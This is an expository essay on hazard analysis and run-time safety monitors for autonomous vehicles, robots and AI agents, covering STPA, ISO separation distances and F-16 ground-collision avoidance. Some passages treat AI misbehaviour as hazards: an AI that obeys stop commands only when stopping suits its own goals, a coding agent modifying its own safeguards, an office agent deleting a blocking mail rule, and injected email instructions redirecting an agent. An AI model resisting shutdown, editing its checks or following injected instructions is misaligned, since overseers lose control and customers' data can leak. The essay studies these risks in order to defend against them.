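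For a similar reason, Chambers found that periodic reassessment can miss risks that change. If a site reviews its risks once a year and a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the change will go unreviewed for six months on average. Reviewing after a trigger would be faster, but somebody has to notice the trigger, and Chambers found that AI-related risks often stay hidden until a potentially critical incident. In his "drift" row, he lists periodic software updates and performance monitoring as the existing safeguards and recommends adding algorithms that detect drift as it happens. His adapted methods show where continuous monitoring is necessary, but he says engineers still have to develop it.

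### GRIP and the taped-over sensor

Chambers confined his assessment to AI-related hazards. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, focused more on the people around the machine. They developed GRIP (Guarding Robot Interaction Performance), a digital safety management system for workplaces with robots. Steijn, van Oosterhout and van Gulijk explain it through a fictional accident in *A scientific approach to get a GRIP on practical robot safety* (2021).

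Carrie is a warehouse vehicle that carries crates along a route marked with yellow lines. Because some loads are an awkward size, the workers glue a pallet on top. The pallet partly covers the sensors that prevent collisions, so the vehicle stops at every corner. Somebody puts duct tape over the sensor to prevent these stops. Carrie later runs into an employee, who goes to hospital with serious abrasions to his knee and lower leg.

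The researchers analyse the accident in three ways. The first uses Storybuilder, a Dutch database of about 26,000 workplace accidents arranged as bow-tie diagrams. In its terms, the collision sensor was present but not in use, because the staff had chosen speed over safety when the two conflicted in transport. An investigator could then check whether other companies had similar accidents.

Another analysis uses a model of human teamwork, in which the result of one interaction affects the next, to explain why sensible people might disable a safeguard. The workers come to trust Carrie and give it more awkward loads. The pallet slows the work, time pressure and stress increase, and the tape restores the pace.

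According to the legal analysis, the breach occurred long before the collision. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, gluing on the pallet made Carrie a new machine, and whoever did so took on a manufacturer's duty to have it assessed. Staff are unlikely to expect this. The researchers also note that a manufacturer does not have to share its risk analysis with the buyer. The warehouse's safety expert therefore has only the instruction manual, which covers the remaining risks but not the reasoning behind the design.

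GRIP turns these ideas into three steps that its developers call model, measure and monitor. Van Gulijk describes them in a companion paper:

- Model: a grid lists the characteristics of the worker, the robot and the surroundings that can affect safety, from protective equipment to time pressure and trust.
- Measure: staff answer a digital questionnaire about those characteristics, and a coloured wheel displays the weak areas.
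- Monitor: the same answers cut a general bow-tie diagram down to the safeguards the site actually uses. Managers then gather evidence that each one still works, and employees report problems to a chatbot in their own words.

A monthly check of the collision sensor, or one report to the chatbot about the tape, could have prevented Carrie's accident. An SMS already provides audits and incident reports, so the story supports the case for extending it. But the story is invented, and its vehicle follows a fixed route. An inspector can also see tape on a sensor, whereas a vision system that performs badly in new lighting has no visible fault.

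Two organisations that advise on robot safety tried GRIP on one case each, before the monitoring step was ready. They liked the quick overview but asked for fewer questions and for five-point scales instead of yes-or-no answers. They also felt that an assessor had to see the robot in person to understand all the safety aspects. The trials tested whether GRIP was convenient to use, not whether it prevented accidents.

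### Separated zones in mining

Open-pit mines with driverless haul trucks are a working example of an extended SMS. A mine can reserve roads and dumping areas for the trucks, put gates at the entrances, and admit people or manned vehicles only with a controller's permission. It can also require each manned vehicle to carry a transmitter that reports its position to the trucks' control system. A locked gate is an engineering control, so it ranks above the permission rule in the hierarchy of controls.

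*System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021) explains why such measures matter. It is a white paper from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, which brings together mining companies, equipment makers and regulators, among others. The paper treats the SMS as the middle of three layers, with the law outside it and the engineering of the particular system inside. It warns that engineers will probably be unable to credit a significant reduction in risk to software that relies on machine learning or complex processing of sensor data. The reduction has to come from elsewhere, such as simpler and independent software, mechanical devices or rules for people. A mine should be acceptably safe without relying on a truck's trained program to detect pedestrians, even if the program detects them well.

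Zone boundaries take work to maintain. The white paper lists conditions that complicate automation in mines: dumping locations move, new mining areas open, and manually driven machines and equipment from several vendors operate side by side. Each time the layout changes, the mine has to update the trucks' maps, the gates, the signs and the drivers' instructions together. A mistake in any of them could let a person into a zone that the control system treats as empty. Change management, an ordinary part of an SMS, is therefore one of the main safeguards.

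Railways have used separation for longer. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and signals control the trains, and say such automated systems have good safety records. Those records reflect both automation and separation, so they are weak evidence about machines that work among people. Closing the factory vehicle's cell to people would also lose much of the benefit of a vehicle that can navigate around them.

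### Somebody still has to think of the case

Critics of this approach argue that a guide word is not enough to identify a hazard. "Misinterpretation" is a good prompt, but someone still has to think of a reflective floor. If nobody does, the worksheet will look complete but omit the hazard.

York's own researchers take the difficulty seriously. Osborne and Hawkins point out in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that a traditional system has a human in charge who can react safely to the unexpected. Without that person, developers need more confidence before operation begins that they have understood all the possible hazardous scenarios. Companies have always had incomplete hazard lists, so the gaps become more dangerous when the machine works alone. McDermid and colleagues think that for many autonomous systems it is only realistic to identify hazards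 scenario by scenario, and they acknowledge the question of whether the scenarios are sufficient.

Defenders of the extended SMS reply that a cap on the vehicle's speed, for example, protects people even if nobody thought of the reflective floor. Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to plan for operation outside the approved limits. They must show that the system can recognise those limits and has a strategy for minimising risk beyond them.

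The remaining reply is that the search continues after deployment. The University of York's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* accepts that parts of a safety case may prove wrong or insufficient in operation. It recommends basing checks on known sources of uncertainty, so that the operator can detect a departure from intended behaviour and update the safety case.

These replies are convincing for hazards that give a warning, but less so when the first sign is the accident. If the vehicle brakes oddly on a shiny floor several times before it hits anything, a good reporting system may pick up the pattern. But a vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space may also fail to recognise that it has left its approved conditions, because both judgements rely on the same vision system. The office agent can also cause harm without warning, since one email can disclose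 a customer's records and the disclosure cannot be undone.

### Little evidence on whether the additions work

In November 2026, Schulte, Kander and colleagues, mostly from American public health and safety bodies, published *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a broad review of AI hazards to workers. They screened more than 20,000 titles and abstracts and selected 216 sources. Fewer than half of these proposed any way to control the hazards, and almost none of the proposed controls had been evaluated empirically. The reviewers call the literature on effectiveness "sparse" and say that it rests mainly on opinion and experience.

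Only 27 of the sources dealt with physical injury, and 11 of those were primary research. Far more dealt with job loss or stress. The review also cites a correlation of 0.717 between the share of businesses using AI and the rate of workplace accidents across EU countries in 2021. This correlation is weak evidence that AI causes accidents, because countries differ in their mix of industries and in how fully they record accidents.

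The controls may still work despite the lack of evaluations. Fences, speed limits and emergency stops have a long history with conventional machines, but newer controls, such as the AI guide words, drift detectors and briefings after each software update, do not. One way to test the newer controls would be to give two groups of similar sites the same vehicles, add these controls at only one group, and compare injuries and near misses per hour of operation.

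## Second view: treat safety as control of the whole system

Analysts using an adapted HAZOP or FMECA still start from the parts of a machine and look for ways each could deviate or fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this the wrong starting point for systems that depend on software. In her view, many accidents happen even though every part does what its designers specified, because nobody kept the interactions between the parts within safe bounds. She therefore argues that analysts should work out what has to be controlled, who or what controls it, and how that control could be inadequate.

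### Accidents in which nothing broke

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples, including the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. The lander had to shut off its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs registered the ground. Unfolding the legs caused the sensors to send false signals. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not include it, and the programmers had made the software start checking the sensors early to spread the processor's workload. The software treated the false signals as a touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

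In the other example, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars were parked on a moving ferry, the device disabled them, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived. More reliable components would not have helped in either case.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Designers, managers and regulators impose constraints on a system, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and need feedback to know whether the constraints hold. They can lose control because a part breaks, a requirement is wrong or a report arrives late. Leveson groups Reason's Swiss cheese model with the older theories she wants to replace, because it too presents an accident as a chain of failures. Her model fits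 the case of the factory vehicle that mistook a reflective floor for open space.

### STPA on the command "proceed"

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. A hypothetical analysis of the factory vehicle can illustrate STPA's four steps.

The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, here an injured worker or damaged equipment, and then on the hazards. Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" more narrowly than most safety managers do. They mean a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings and that the system never needs to be in. A moving, loaded vehicle does not qualify, because the factory needs it to move. These states do:

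- H1: the vehicle is closer to a person in its path than the distance it needs to stop.
- H2: the vehicle moves while someone is loading or repairing it.
- H3: the vehicle blocks an escape route.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H1, the vehicle must always keep its stopping distance from people. That distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs about 1.9 metres. If a busy computer doubles the delay and an oily floor halves the deceleration, it needs 3.75 metres. Neither change is necessarily a failure of any part.

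The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For the vehicle it might have four controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Site management | Speed limits, zones, approval of software updates | Incident reports, audits |
| Remote operator | Override, stop | Position, camera view, fault messages |
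| Dispatch software | Delivery tasks | Position, load, progress |
| Driving program | Proceed, steer, stop | Camera and LiDAR data, wheel speed |

Each controller has a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. The operator's model is a belief, and the driving program's is a map with objects marked on it. Accidents often begin when a controller's model doesn't match reality.

In step three the team takes each command and looks for circumstances that would make it unsafe. Suppose the driving program sends "proceed" to the motors for as long as the vehicle should keep moving. There are four ways in which that could lead to a hazard:

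| How the command is unsafe | Example for "proceed" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The vehicle stays in front of a fire exit during an evacuation | H3 |
| Given when unsafe | A fitter is kneeling in the vehicle's path | H1 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | A worker is still strapping down the load | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The vehicle runs past its stopping point towards someone at a machine | H1 |

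Every entry has to describe the actual circumstances and leave out the reason for the mistake. This partly answers the complaint that the adapted HAZOP still needs somebody to think of the reflective floor. The team can forbid the vehicle to proceed towards a person before anyone has thought of why it might. The four categories, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete, are complete only as ways in which a command can be wrong. The team still has to think of the circumstances in the middle column.

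The last step is to work backwards from each unsafe command to its causes. In the case of the kneeling fitter, the vehicle's computer may have failed, its algorithm may be unsuitable, or the dispatch software may have sent a bad instruction. The program's model of the aisle may also be wrong. Glare may distort the camera image, the program may mistake the fitter for a toolbox even in a good image, the data may arrive late, or no sensor may cover the area near the floor. The team also looks for cases where the right command has no effect, such as when the program orders a stop but an overweight load keeps the vehicle moving.

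These causes lead to constraints on particular controllers. The driving program must stop sending "proceed" when a person is within stopping distance. The dispatch software must not assign a load heavier than the load engineers used to calculate that distance, and management must have the braking retested when the floor changes. STPA produces these constraints, but other mechanisms have to enforce them while the vehicle is operating.

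Leveson and Thomas also describe a real analysis of this kind, which Nathaniel Peper carried out for a master's thesis at MIT in 2017. An aircraft factory was introducing robots and large automated ground vehicles, which workers drove with handheld controls. Eight specialists from the plant took part in the analysis, which lasted three weeks and took about 300 hours in total. The handbook lists nine causal scenarios for just one unsafe command, driving the vehicle when the movement would bring it too close to an object. The scenarios range from an untrained operator to an obstacle above the scanners' field of view.

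The team found that if neither the driver nor the safety scanners detected an obstacle, nothing else would prevent a collision. Workers elsewhere in the company had bypassed such scanners to keep up with the production schedule, much as the fictional warehouse staff taped over Carrie's sensor. The next driver would have had no sign that the scanners were off. The team discussed adding a warning light or tone for that situation, and motors that stop when they meet resistance.

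### The same steps for "send message"

For the office agent, the losses might be a leak of private data and a promise the company cannot keep. One hazard is that a message containing a customer's records is on its way to somebody else. The control structure includes the customer service manager, the agent and the mail server.

For the "send message" command, it is unsafe for the agent to send nothing when a customer who has reported a dangerous fault needs a warning. It is also unsafe to send the message to the wrong person, or to send it before the database has confirmed the address. The duration category does not apply, because a single message is sent in an instant.

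The agent may send a customer's records to the wrong address because two customers have the same name, the database holds an old address, or a stranger has written instructions into an email that the agent follows. Feedback is also poor, since the company may learn of a mistake only when someone complains. The most useful constraint may therefore be on the mail server, which could refuse to send a customer's records to any address not on that customer's file. This would work whatever caused the agent's error, provided the file is correct.

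### Robots, quarries and programs that change

In *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021) tried STPA on a collaborative robot, which works beside people without a fence. At the time, the standards for such robots did not prescribe a particular method of safety assessment. The robot had a heavy-duty arm on a self-driving base with three modes. The base travelled by itself between tasks, stood still while a worker guided the arm by hand, and followed the worker sideways during drilling. A movement that was correct in one mode could injure the worker in another, so one hazard was the robot moving while the worker was picking up an object. The analysis covered only the module that controlled the base.

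Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, used the method on driverless vehicles that carry rock between two crushers in a quarry, alongside machines with human drivers. They studied how a remote operator takes over one vehicle from the fleet control system. In a first brainstorming session on a simplified diagram, they identified 15 unsafe commands. One was "approve checkout", the message that releases a vehicle to remote control. If the fleet system sends it by mistake, the vehicle may be moving with no controller connected.

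The quarry study also exposed a limitation of STPA. Analysts consider one command at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations of commands and cases in which two machines have inconsistent information about the site's state. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding a model of each machine's states. Engineers can use Petri nets, which are mathematical diagrams of how states follow one another, to check whether two machines could wait for each other indefinitely and whether a vehicle can always reach a safe state.

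Researchers have also applied STPA to software that changes or learns. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) covers programs that adjust themselves while running, and mentions existing extensions of STPA to cybersecurity and to human and organisational factors. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes a version called DeepSTPA for systems with trained components. Another proposal had adapted HAZOP for the same purpose by giving it a hierarchical structure, but the DeepSTPA paper calls STPA "arguably more effective" for such complex systems.

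### Does STPA find more, and does that prevent accidents?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with fault trees, FMECA, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more, at much lower cost. However, they developed STPA themselves, and the handbook gives no counts.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) give counts in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and two hours to apply it. They wrote safety requirements, which are statements of what the software must or must not do. The experiment did not include HAZOP, but its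 version of FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) used the risk priority numbers found in FMECA.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. This contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, at least for beginners, although STPA still produced slightly more requirements per minute. The first column adds up to 100% because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared each method with everything the students reported, rather than with a list of requirements experts knew to be necessary. A method could therefore score well by generating many unimportant requirements. The counts also came from only three final group reports per method.

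Neither the experiment nor the handbook's comparisons measured accidents, so they cannot show that finding more scenarios prevents more accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a trial at Google that comes closer. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects. Finding these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. Prevention also depends on what happens after the analysis. If a site can afford only five new safeguards, a longer list of scenarios helps only if it leads the site to choose better safeguards.

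### Applying the idea to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An office agent that retrieves the correct record every time is reliable, but it is unsafe if it sends the record to anyone who asks. Another lesson is that organisations under cost pressure tend to move towards higher risk, predictably enough that managers can watch for it. The last lesson, which Dobbe considers the most important, is to avoid blaming individuals after an accident, because blame makes it harder to understand how the whole system contributed.

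Dobbe sets four conditions for control: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. He finds these conditions missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, aided by a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs and had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and there was no safeguard against unjustified accusations. Improving the system's statistical accuracy would not have fixed any of these faults.

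Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, make a similar case for agents based on generative AI. The traditional response to human error is to train or discipline the person, and the equivalent for an agent is to retrain the model. Safety engineers prefer to change the surroundings as well, so that the errors they cannot prevent do less harm. Bellay and colleagues find a counterpart in agents for each of twelve well-known causes of human error. The counterpart of fatigue, for instance, is having to take in more information than the agent can process. They recommend narrower interfaces between the agent and other software, and a second agent to look for plans whose steps are harmless individually but dangerous together. Theirs is a position paper and does not include an STPA.

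AI researchers use "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list AI-specific causes for each part of a control loop, which analysts can use as prompts in the last step of STPA. One cause is that the system's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys a stop command only if stopping does not interfere with those goals. Another is that the AI processes information much faster than the people in charge of it. Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI, and left out groups of interacting agents and AI that modifies its own training.

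The most detailed application is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might use a coding agent on its own software. The control structure has three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The paper identifies eight hazards and 22 unsafe commands. One unsafe command is the oversight team shutting the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. Possible causes include slow approval and delayed monitoring data. Where the public documents gave a figure, people reviewed flagged activity about 30 minutes after the agent had finished. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how quickly the organisation responds.

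Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They used one to look for gaps in an organisation's published plans, and found that a named executive team could authorise wider use of a model before a full audit was complete, but that nobody was named as having the authority to restrict its use. The other, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), traces how ordinary variations in work can combine. For example, over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete alerts that have never caught anything. Each decision would seem reasonable, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once. The researchers had no internal data, so they could not tell whether this happens at any company.

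### Effort, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA takes a lot of work. Peper's team spent 300 hours on one production process, and the 22 unsafe commands in the coding-agent study led to about 250 scenarios, which the researchers had to condense into 35 general types. Defenders reply that a team can begin with the worst losses and get useful results early, as the Google engineers did. Language models can also help, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents a tool that uses them. Carlucci and colleagues had one model generate their scenarios and another sort them, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

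Software updates add to the work. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the links between hazards, commands and causes, so a team can trace which hazards a planned change affects. This works well for a new conveyor or a different shift pattern. But after a supplier retrains the driving program, the team has to recheck every cause that involves the program's model of its surroundings.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods and say that STPA at least lets others audit the judgements. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. It sorts scenarios by whether control broke down in the decision, the feedback,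 the command's path to the machine, or the machine's response. This can expose a missing scenario for a command in the diagram, but it is less likely to help if the team left someone out of the diagram, such as the contractor who updates the vehicle's maps.

The lack of probabilities may trouble a safety manager more, because a risk matrix requires them. Leveson argues that failure rates mean little for software and human behaviour, which are not random in the way that bearing wear is. Dobbe adds that a low probability of error is not a guarantee and can hide the conditions in which a system is dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings, because estimates from public information would have looked more precise than they were. These are good reasons not to invent numbers, as the sensitivity of Chambers's ranking to a single score shows, but they do not justify ignoring numbers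 that a site can measure. After a year of operation, the factory could count how often the vehicle came closer to a person than its stopping distance, and use that count to decide where to spend its money.

The hardest problem for STPA is an agent that can change the control structure. The diagram is accurate only if controllers keep authority over whatever they control. In the coding-agent study, the agents can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically able to try to modify it. The office agent could do something similar by accident if it had permission to edit mail rules. It might delete the rule that checks recipients because the rule had blocked a legitimate reply.

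The analysis can include this possibility. Carlucci and colleagues treat it as a hazard for an AI system to have any influence on the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge it. From this they derive the constraint that people must maintain these independently, which is useful only if someone can enforce it. Barrett and colleagues concede that no effective control structure may be possible for some very advanced AI. They suggest that modelling would still be worthwhile if designers learned from it that they should not build the system. The office agent is an easier case, because the company can deny it permission to edit the mail rules.

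## Third view: limit the agent from outside

STPA can produce a constraint such as "do not proceed when a person is within stopping distance", but something has to enforce it while the vehicle is moving. Supporters of the third view would enforce it with a safety monitor, a separate mechanism simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Nobody then has to predict what the agent will choose to do, as long as the monitor prevents dangerous actions from taking effect.

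*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory that works this way. The Robotarium is a 12-by-14-foot arena of small wheeled robots that outside users can control by uploading programs. Checking every program in advance would take the staff far too long, so the lab treats each one as a black box and filters its commands, altering any that would make two robots collide.

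### A complex controller and a simple fallback

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture, combines a complex controller with a simple one. In the factory vehicle, the complex controller would be the driving program, which does the useful work but which nobody can fully verify. The simple controller is a fallback with one task, such as applying the brakes. A monitor checks each command from the driving program, and a switch passes on either that command or the fallback's.

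*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. If aₜ is the driving program's command at time t and b is the fallback's command, the command uₜ that reaches the motors is:

uₜ = aₜ if the predicted next state is in the safe set

uₜ = b otherwise

The monitor only has to predict where the vehicle will be a moment later, which depends on the vehicle's speed, steering and brakes. It can do this without information about how the program produced aₜ.

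The safe set is smaller than it might seem, because a vehicle that has not hit anything yet may already be unable to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Suppose the factory vehicle is heading for a parked machine at speed v, and can brake at a metres per second squared. Even if the brakes act instantly, it can stop within the distance d only if

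v ≤ √(2ad)

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. For example, a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1.875 metres per second squared needs 0.6 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until the gap is 0.5 metres, the vehicle will hit the machine at about 0.6 metres per second.

Engineers can locate that last moment in two ways. They can calculate the safe set in advance, which is practical for a vehicle on a flat floor but can become infeasible for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can keep simulating the fallback manoeuvre as the machine moves, and intervene when the simulated manoeuvre only just succeeds. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

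The designers also have to decide when the driving program gets control back. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the vehicle may jerk between driving and braking. A "latched" monitor keeps the fallback active until a further condition is met, such as a worker having checked the aisle. Some newer filters avoid the abrupt switch by replacing an unsafe command with the closest safe one, though they need more computing power.

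A monitor also makes software updates easier to manage than STPA does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when the driving program changes, because its guarantee does not depend on that program. Worn brakes or a heavier load would still require a new calculation, because the guarantee depends on the vehicle.

Hobbs and colleagues do not think a monitor removes the need for confidence in the main controller. A monitor adds parts that can fail and openings for attackers, and regulators may want to see more evidence. If a simple controller can do the whole job, they advise using it without a monitor.

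### How far the vehicle must stay from a person

A parked machine stays where it is, but a person may walk towards the vehicle while it is braking. The separation distance S therefore has to cover the person's travel until the vehicle has stopped, the vehicle's stopping distance from the STPA example, and a margin for errors in measurement:

S = w(t + v/a) + (vt + v²/2a) + m

Here w is the person's walking speed, t is the time before the brakes act, v/a is the time the vehicle then takes to stop, and m is the margin. Suppose w is 1.6 metres per second, t is 0.2 seconds, the deceleration a is 1.875 metres per second squared, and m is 0.3 metres.

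| | Vehicle at 1.5 m/s | Vehicle at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the vehicle has stopped | 1.0 s | 0.47 s |
| Person's travel | 1.6 m | 0.75 m |
| Vehicle's travel | 0.9 m | 0.17 m |
| Margin | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Separation distance | 2.8 m | 1.2 m |

Cutting the speed to a third reduces the stopping distance by more than half. It also depends on how well the vehicle brakes. If oil on the floor halves the deceleration, the faster vehicle needs 4.7 metres to stop, so a monitor still set to 2.8 metres would act too late.

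Current safety standards use similar reasoning. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, specifies where to position safeguards such as laser scanners so that a machine becomes safe before a person can reach the danger. Pilz, a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the basic formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* as S = (K × T) + D + Z, where S is the distance between the safeguard and the danger. K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second for walking, and T is the response time of the whole system. D is how far a part of the body can move past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, and Z is a supplementary distance.

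The 2024 edition adds a dynamic separation distance for mobile machines when the direction a person will come from is unknown. It also defines "speed and separation control", a safety function that maintains this distance by changing the machine's speed or path. The edition does not cover people who run, jump or fall. A worker running at 3 metres per second would increase the separation distance in the example from 2.8 to 4.2 metres.

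Another standard, ISO 10218, covers industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions, its second part now includes speed and separation monitoring, which was previously in a specification for collaborative robots. However, that part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover the mobility of robots on driverless trucks or mobile platforms. It could apply to a robot arm mounted on the factory vehicle, but not to the vehicle's driving.

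Schön, a product manager at Pilz, names ISO 3691-4 in *Navigate autonomous mobile robots safely* as the relevant standard for mobile robots that plan their own paths. Machine-specific standards like this one take precedence over ISO 13855 where they differ. Schön adds that these robots must be able to switch quickly between protection zones. The factory vehicle, for example, could use a shorter zone after slowing down.

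### A fixed fence or zones that move

A fence is simpler than any of this. It works in the dark and needs no sensors, but it keeps people out even when the vehicle is somewhere else. *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans* (Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that the proposal for the EU's new Machinery Regulation allowed manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines either to enclose the area or to fit devices that detect objects.

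The researchers used a computer simulation to compare a fixed zone, in this case an unfenced slow zone, with zones redrawn in real time. Robots crossed a 32-by-32 grid of cells, and pedestrians walked across their path in a corridor 16 cells wide. Under the fixed rule, the robots moved at half speed throughout the corridor, even when it was empty. Under the dynamic rule, they moved at full speed but could not enter the 3-by-3 block of cells around any pedestrian.

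With few pedestrians, the robots completed more trips under the dynamic rule. The advantage disappeared at about 25 pedestrians, and above that number the fixed zone was better. When the researchers enlarged the personal zones to 5 by 5 cells, the break-even point fell to about nine pedestrians. At both break-even points, the personal zones would cover about 44% of the corridor if none overlapped. These thresholds apply only to the simulated grid, but a factory could make the same comparison with its own layout. It might choose dynamic zones for a quiet night shift and a fixed slow zone for the change of shifts.

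That simulation assumed the system always knew where everybody was. In a second simulation, some position reports failed to arrive, and the forbidden area around a pedestrian whose report was missing grew to include the places the person might have reached. If robots must avoid every cell that might contain a person, the whole area can soon become off limits, which Saffre and colleagues call "paralysis". Ignoring very small probabilities keeps the robots moving, but they sometimes come closer to people than intended. The researchers do not currently recommend this approach.

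They conclude that confidence in the data matters more than precision. A robot can keep its distance from Alice if there is 99.9999% confidence that she is at least 8 metres away, even if her exact position is unknown. An exact position with only 85% confidence is not good enough.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Some of the best evidence from operational use comes from the F-16 fighter. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Since late 2014, the US Air Force has used a monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to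 the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the system, which the company helped develop, has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft and is installed on more than 600 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by controlled flight into terrain.

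The monitor had to act neither too late nor too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that pilots would not find an intervention a nuisance if it came within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. They ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead them to do so.

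Auto GCAS shows that a monitor can work without any model of the main controller, in this case a pilot who may be unconscious. It is weaker evidence about monitors for AI in a factory, where a fitter may step out from behind a rack, because the ground does not move and the aircraft carries a map of it. Both organisations report the number of saves but not how often the system failed or intervened needlessly.

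Pilots also seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, so the monitor seldom has to act. A monitor that catches 98% of dangerous commands misses one in 50. If the main controller issues one such command a year, the monitor will miss one every 50 years on average. If the main controller is a poor driving program that issues 50 a week, the monitor will miss one a week on average.

### Rules and labels for the office agent

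For the office agent, the monitor would be a program that checks each tool call (a request from the agent to other software, such as "send this email"). *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for one with a calendar agent. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. With no attacker involved and every tool working correctly, the agent moves the meeting but includes details of the appointment in its email to colleagues.

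The researchers use an adapted form of STPA to find such hazards, then turn the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce. There are four types of rule, which might apply to the office agent as follows:

| Rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | The agent tries to send a customer's records to an address not on that customer's file |
| Must | Requires another call | After changing a customer's address, the agent has to notify the old address |
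| Allow | Lets the call through without asking anyone | The agent acknowledges a message using an approved template |
| Confirm | Waits for a person's approval | The agent tries to send a contract to a new supplier |

Many of these rules depend on labels. The customer database could mark each record as private to one customer, and anything the agent derives from that record would inherit the same label or a stricter one. Tools would also have labels, such as one for tools that can send data outside the company. The monitor can then stop private data from reaching those tools without interpreting the text. Doshi and colleagues propose making such labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, where similar descriptions are currently optional.

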